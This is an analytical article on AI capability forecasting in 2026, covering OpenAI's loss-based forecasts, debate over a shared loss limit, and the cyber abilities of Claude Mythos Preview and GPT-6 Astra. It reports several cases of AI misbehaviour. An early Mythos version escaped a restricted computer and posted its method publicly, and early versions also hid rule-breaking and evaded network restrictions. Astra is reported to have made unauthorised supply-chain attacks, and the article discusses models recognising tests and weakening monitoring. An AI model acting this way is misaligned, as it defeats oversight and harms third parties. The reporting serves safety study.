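Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, because it can give likely tokens short codes and save long codes for surprising ones. In his simplified picture, pretraining builds the compressor, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out abilities it already has. He gives loss so much weight because it directly measures how well the model compresses text.

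OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. It reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for loss:

| Loss | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
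| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The percentages are e^−L, where L is the loss, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. They are geometric averages, so a model that gives half the tokens a probability of 88% and the other half 25% has an average of 47%.

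The improvement from 40% to 47% is per token, so it multiplies over many tokens. Over 100 tokens of code, a loss difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual code a probability about e^15, or 3 million, times as high as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and he stresses that it wasn't clear in advance that they would appear at those losses. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

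An ability can also appear long after a model first reaches the loss that Pachocki associates with it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which had almost the same loss, came out a year and a half later. Even if a low loss means that a model could gain an ability with the right training method, a forecaster can't use the loss to predict when someone will find that method.

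### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He extrapolated this range from recent progress. He doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The range includes 0.693, the loss at which the average probability is exactly 50%, but there is no known reason for new abilities to appear there.

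Because he doesn't name an ability, almost any impressive result could count as a success. AI companies announce such results every few months, so one more would be weak evidence. A fair test would start with a list, written now, of tasks in fields such as biology, engineering and AI research that no current model can do at all. The forecast would succeed if, after the same post-training, a model in the range could do some of those tasks and a model with a loss of 0.76 could not do them.

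The forecast would fail if the new model only got better at tasks models could already do at a loss of 0.76. It would also be much less useful if new abilities appeared without a lower loss, for example because reinforcement learning improved. Post-training will keep improving while loss falls, so nobody could tell these cases apart without the comparison at 0.76.

Failure would be hard to establish, though. If a latent ability can take 18 months to surface, as reasoning did after GPT-4, a disappointing first model wouldn't prove failure. The test would need a deadline, perhaps two years after the first model in the range. OpenAI would also have to run the comparison or give someone else access to both base models.

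Pachocki also expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well, and models to notice more often that they are in a test or in training. Testers can look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model could notice a test without mentioning it. If a model in the range recognised tests no more often than its predecessors, and auditors had other evidence that it wasn't hiding such recognition, that would be evidence against his forecast.

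### How quickly OpenAI's loss fell

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, analysed OpenAI's data two days after its release. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR gets ratios from four to ten when it fits the trend in other ways, according to the Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

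The early line averages over two different periods. Most of the fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then loss barely moved for almost three years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the simplest explanation for the break in 2026 is a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then scaled up several times in quick succession with compute it already had.

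Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He attributes only a smaller part to AI doing the work, although he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The choice of explanation makes a large difference to when a model might reach the forecast range. If loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, the rate would have been about 0.041 a year. That gives three possible timetables, starting from 0.76:

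| Rate of fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's fit since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.041 | Average since GPT-4 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.022 | METR's fit before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

If gw is right, the fastest rate should fall once OpenAI has used up its backlog. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly started solving open mathematical problems. That could keep the rate from falling. Unlike many mathematical proofs, experiments on training methods take time and compute, but he points out that researchers in this field have often missed simple ideas for years.

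Anthropic's curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal model, offers a partial check on gw's account because Anthropic had no comparable stall. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. This fits gw's account, since a company with less to catch up on would speed up less. It also suggests that something beyond OpenAI's backlog has sped up pretraining. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

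### Problems with the measurements

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, according to thezvi. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but thezvi doubts it. OpenAI used the same sample for every model, so a few unusually hard files would raise all the losses and mostly cancel out in a comparison. A bigger worry is that OpenAI relies on these numbers more than any others to judge its pretraining. If a team keeps choosing the methods that do best on one sample of code, it will tend to find methods that suit that sample, and its loss there can fall faster than its loss on other text.

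The figures may also not be adjusted for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the new one splits it into 285. If two models predict the file equally well, with a total loss of 270, the older model has a loss of 270/300 = 0.90 per token and the newer one 270/285 ≈ 0.95. The newer model has a higher loss per token only because its tokens cover more text on average.

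A correction of that size would add about 0.01 a year to the early rate of improvement and reduce METR's ratio from seven to about five. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies use bits per byte to make such comparisons:

bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

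Both models in the example score about 0.39. Microsoft has shown that different companies' models can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores needed no conversion.

Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They decided they couldn't use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

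If data matters that much at full size too, OpenAI's curve reflects both the models' general ability and how much code they were trained on. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has learned nothing more about chemistry or law. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, saying that their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability, given what OpenAI trained them on.

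The hardest problem for his forecast may be the unknown floor, the equivalent for this code of E in the Chinchilla formula. As models approach the floor, each further reduction in loss becomes harder and represents a larger improvement. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^−0.15, as in the Marin example, where C is effective compute. The step from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the forecast range, could then require very different amounts:

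| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.76 | Removable loss at 0.69 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 8x |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 46x |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 850x |
| 0.70 | 0.06 | Out of reach | None is enough |

If the floor is 0.50, Pachocki is forecasting the result of a fairly ordinary step, but if it is 0.65, the step is larger than the one from GPT-4 to the present model, and it would be surprising if new abilities didn't appear.

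### Why benchmark scores show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, started to rise faster in February 2026, as benchmark scores should have if loss tracks general ability. In a note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that gains more from doing so can score higher with the same loss.

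Suppose an index rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, better reasoning adds 13 points and lower loss adds 2. In the second, better reasoning adds 3 and lower loss adds 12. The index rises at the same rate in both years, although loss falls much faster in the second.

The earlier history fits this idea. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat and reasoning models were about to arrive. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links this to several developments around that time, including more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. An index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

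METR says it reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports, and this note offers only a possible explanation. Someone could test the explanation by giving every model the same questions and making it answer immediately. If the explanation is right, scores should have risen slowly from 2023 to 2025 and quickly in 2026. If these scores show no break either, it becomes more likely that OpenAI's models have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than they have in general.

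### Faster progress at Anthropic without faster growth in compute

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's report in German.

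METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. A forecast that extrapolated the old relation between Anthropic's compute and its scores would have been about a year behind by October 2026, even with exact compute figures. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explains most of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and does little research on its own.

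This is consistent with the indices showing no break, because the AECI trend covers one company's models, including unreleased ones, and changed months before OpenAI's loss did. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a forecaster who sees only public releases gets a somewhat slower trend.

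METR's broader judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold. The estimate could be too high because AECI mainly covers tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful models became in practice. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

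### The case for a shared limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. After that, developers would set the next limit. He also wants shared standards to be ready by the time anyone first uses such a model, both for testing it and for looking for flaws in the developer's argument that it is safe.

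A limit on loss fits well with how developers plan a training run. They can forecast the final loss from small models, choose a run that should stay above the limit, and watch the loss during training. They can't use a score on a finished model's abilities this way, because it is available only after training. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

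Better training methods also lower loss, but a legal threshold based on training compute doesn't account for them. Tenobrus, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that this makes perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since compute efficiency seems to be a large part of what AI is speeding up. Loss has also stayed useful since GPT-3.5, while one benchmark after another has become too easy for new models.

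The best argument for the limit concerns abilities that nobody is testing for. A developer can't cap a model's score on a test that doesn't exist, but it can decide not to go below a loss of 0.70 until it has better ways to monitor the model. Not knowing what a model could do below that loss is then a reason to stop. Kaplan partly supports this argument. According to IT之家, he acknowledges that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. Lower loss may therefore weaken the monitoring that developers depend on.

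But Pachocki's argument doesn't determine where to put the limit. If nobody could predict which abilities would appear at 0.76, nobody knows whether the next dangerous one will appear at 0.74 or 0.68. A cautious limit would have to be close to the present level, so it would also stop developers who were in no danger of crossing an important threshold.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomes the data and wants to work on shared measures, but he gives three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

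Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, as Pachocki concedes. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, so a limit would still restrain progress in the long run. That answer is weak for a safety rule, because o3's developers got much more capability out of a base model that had hardly changed. Nobody knows how much more someone could get out of a base model with a loss of 0.76.

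A developer could also manipulate the loss it reports. Kaplan thinks that changes in training could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. For example, a developer could measure the loss before lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or move some of the code from pretraining to a later stage. Pachocki himself says that new methods can make the stages harder to tell apart. Auditors could prevent some of this manipulation by specifying when and how developers measure the loss, but they would need to understand each company's training process in detail.

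Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit might make models less safe. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards results and can teach a model to cheat when the task is badly designed. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also relays Anthropic's concern that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, and that progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

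Kaplan cites automated misalignment scores to support the claim that bigger base models aren't the more dangerous route. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better. The larger models did better, but Kaplan warns that they may also be better at recognising a test. Pachocki expects this to happen as loss falls, so the same scores could mean that larger models behave better or that they hide bad behaviour better. The scores also don't compare a small base model with heavy reinforcement learning against a large one with little, which is the choice a limit would create.

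Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's score on an index of abilities such as the ECI, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check these figures on models that outsiders can't use. The measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait for a set period after training a frontier model before using it to build the next one.

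This plan covers gains that a loss limit would miss, but most of it depends on tests of a model that already exists. The speed of AI research is also hard to measure. METR had unusual access to one company for 11 weeks and still considered anything from 1.3-fold to threefold plausible, a range too wide for enforcing a precise limit. Developers could fill part of this gap by using loss to plan how much testing and monitoring to prepare before a run, even if loss alone never determined whether the run could go ahead.

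Any common limit would also need a common test. Hindustan Times points to differences in data and tokenizers, and questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a cap. The shared test text would have to stay secret, because a company could train on it to lower its loss without improving its model. Someone outside the companies would have to keep the text and have access to each unreleased base model to measure its loss. Kaplan's embedded auditors could do this.

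## Cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Pachocki linked losses below 0.80 to "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity, but only after models had shown those abilities. Two models made them widely known in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On August 7, OpenAI warned that a model still in development might reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy. Four weeks later, it released that model as GPT-6 Astra. Both companies describe learning about these abilities from models that already existed, whereas Marin published its loss forecast before the run began.

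### What Anthropic knew before the announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview begins its account of the release decision with the training period, when "early indications" suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. Those signs weren't specifically about hacking. Anthropic mentions no earlier forecast in this account, although its policy had until recently been to ask staff for informal ones.

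The early signs worried Anthropic enough that it added a new step. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version from most staff while a small group checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The group found no evidence of hidden goals, and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on February 24.

Anthropic says it learned of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities through testing. Without human help, the model could find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's standard tests made the improvement look much smaller. On CyberGym, which measures how many of 1,507 known flaws a model can reproduce, the score rose from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in every attempt, so the test could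 no longer measure improvement.

The jump was clearest in a test based on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a version of the task that left out some of the browser's defences. The kind of extrapolation OpenAI used on GPT-4's coding can work with success rates below 1%. But Anthropic made this task a formal test only after Opus 4.6 had attempted it, so it had no series of scores from smaller models to extrapolate.

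### How far Mythos Preview departed from the trend

Anthropic measured the jump in general ability with AECI, its internal benchmark index. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its older models and another to those of its newer models, and tried three ways of dividing the two groups. The line for the newer models was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it divided them.

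The outside analysis that suggested a larger training run as a cause estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's progress in two months. It noted that the steepest fit would imply over eight months, and that it might have misread Anthropic's chart. There are several ways to estimate the progress from Anthropic's numbers:

| Method | Progress between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, at the old rate |
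|---|---|
| Steepest fit (4.3x) | 8.6 months |
| Distance above the old trend line | 7 months |
| Scores read off Anthropic's chart | 6 months |
| Gentlest fit (1.86x) | 3.7 months |

The second row uses a later figure from Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That gap equals about five months of progress at the trend's rate, on top of the two months that had passed since Opus 4.6.

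The steepest fit depends almost entirely on two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the recent line would have been about half as steep. Its score is also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

Mythos Preview's larger size plausibly explains the jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, as expected if the gain came from size and not from a general speed-up. One commenter suggested the related explanation that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts training a larger class of model late gets a one-time gain when it does. The jump could also be partly chance, and the analysis describes Mythos Preview as a likely outlier.

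If AI had sped up the research behind Mythos Preview, the jump might have been the start of a lasting acceleration. Anthropic rejected AI assistance as the explanation after interviewing the people responsible for the main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. It gave some outside reviewers more detail but didn't publish it, so the public can't check the claim. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview itself made them about four times as productive, but that gain came too late to explain the jump.

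Anthropic calculated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the rate of progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. It thought doubling the rate would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The outside analysis cited another estimate, that a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. Both calculations start from the same informal poll of staff, so neither is precise.

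Later evidence makes the jump look less like a fluke. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the smallest speedup in Anthropic's fits. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually high point on a trend that had become steeper. But even with a perfect forecast of its AECI score, Anthropic would not have known that the model could break into a browser.

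### OpenAI's warning about Astra

OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of cyber ability in advance. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

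The evidence in August came from experts' assessments and from internal tests over the previous few days, which showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI decided on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and published the warning the next day without scores. It didn't say how far training had progressed, but a model that can carry out long programming tasks has probably finished pretraining. The warning was therefore based on measurements of a partly trained model.

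OpenAI's policy required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

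The warning was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the two-week pause to an earlier incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI had to secure its training and testing systems. It restarted the large run on August 28, three weeks after the warning. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay would have been without the Hugging Face incident.

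OpenAI had an easier task than Anthropic in one respect, because it could learn from Mythos Preview what to look for. OpenAI also had a written threshold for cyber abilities, so its staff knew what to test and what to do if they couldn't rule those abilities out. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview on its own judgement, since its safety policy didn't require the restriction.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

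OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code, up to four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
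| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks, average success) | 27% | 59% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but that score may partly reflect memorization. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws.

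OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections, so they asked it to break into the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

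The security company Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any of the seven in its "Elite" category. Elicitation may partly explain why OpenAI's result was different, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at its highest reasoning setting. The rating also involved judgement, because a browser and an operating system are important targets but are hardly "many" critical systems.

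### The UK institute's Zero Energy test

The second route to a Critical rating is a new attack on a protected target by a model given only a goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested something close to this. On December 1 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI built the network with modern protections and no deliberate way in. Each model had to gain administrator control of the research systems without hints.

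| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are enough to show that success wasn't luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

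The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and the network had automatic protections but nobody watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most companies rely on.

A setup error gave the models another advantage. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, they began with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login details. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got inside, so the results are weak evidence of whether either model could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same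 access, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models beat it so clearly.

Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI concluded its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. This conclusion seems fair for the second route, although the setup error made the target less well protected than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

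AISI's own forecasts were too low. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra, released four months before the year ended, solved it in every completed run. AISI had no earlier scores on the network to extrapolate from.

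AISI had already revised its forecasts several times. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These rates mean growth of 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

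### What an unfinished model can reveal

If an early checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) can carry out an attack, the finished model probably can too. OpenAI's August warning relied on this inference. But a model that fails a test in August may pass it after another month of training, so an early failure doesn't rule out the capability in the finished model.

An early copy of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later copy completed it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the later copy also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The early copy's results, from only weeks before, therefore did not show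 the limit of what the model could do.

Early tests are also poor at finding rare behaviour. Anthropic reports that it saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a team that examines 10,000 interactions has less than a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. It would need to examine about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The review also included few of the very long tasks in which Anthropic most expected problems.

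Ability mostly grows during training, but bad behaviour can become more or less common. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, before some of its most effective safety training. In one of them, a tester asked the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

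Later tests can also complicate a reassuring result. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems when given a very hard hacking task, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 56% of tests. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. On September 28, almost four weeks after release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because they come from different situations. OpenAI had already noted in its report that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

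### Risks before release

An AI company gives its newest models access to its code, its computers and sometimes the training of their successors, often before the safeguards for the public version are ready. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data. The main danger it considered was that a model with this much access could tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

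Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. The most capable model in Anthropic's first regular risk report, published in February, was Opus 4.6. Some outside readers asked whether the report should have included Mythos Preview, since the policy covers internal models that pose significant extra risk.

The risk starts even earlier, during reinforcement learning, when a model can run code and use tools. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, which would be at least a few dozen cases in a sample of that size. In every case Anthropic saw, the model used the internet only to finish its task. A more capable model with worse aims could do more harm with the same access.

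Safety tests can cause incidents too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. AISI reviewed 122 runs of its own cyber tests on seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and used no misuse filters in these tests. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

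OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it is used with tools, including during training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability only from the final tests has to add such protections after the model has already been used internally for weeks.

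California's SB 53 requires a report on a frontier model only by the time it is released, and Astra was released four weeks after the warning. In August, OpenAI called for amending the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing.

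## The record of outside forecasters

AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy is one of many forecasts of AI progress by people outside the AI companies. Enough of these forecasts have now reached their target dates to assess their accuracy.

Outside forecasters and developers predict different things. Marin had chosen its model's size, data and training method before it forecast the model's loss. An outsider usually predicts the best score that any model will reach by a certain date, which also depends on how much companies spend, what methods they find and when they publish.

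The date a result is published can alone decide whether a forecast looks good. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on the mathematics benchmark MATH by June 30, 2022. The record was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7%. On June 30, 2022, Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the result would not have counted, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

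Outsiders may also be forecasting a number that a company already knows. GPT-4, for example, came out seven months after its training ended. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one forecaster says he skipped the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Steinhardt's forecasters worked through Hypermind, a prediction platform, where 60 to 70 people shared a prize pool for each benchmark. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of predicting other events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by then.

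In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and each model gets a rating, as in chess. They extended the trend in the best ratings over time as a straight line, then used an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. On past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 19.7 when they predicted the rating from training compute. Release date probably worked better than compute because it reflects both growing budgets and improving methods.

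The online publication AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual results. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
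|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | MATH, June 2022: 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022: 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022: 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly low |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | Recognising images altered to fool the model, June 2022: 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
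| XPT experts | 2022 | The same: 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026: 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Cybench, January 2026: 66% | 82% | Too low |
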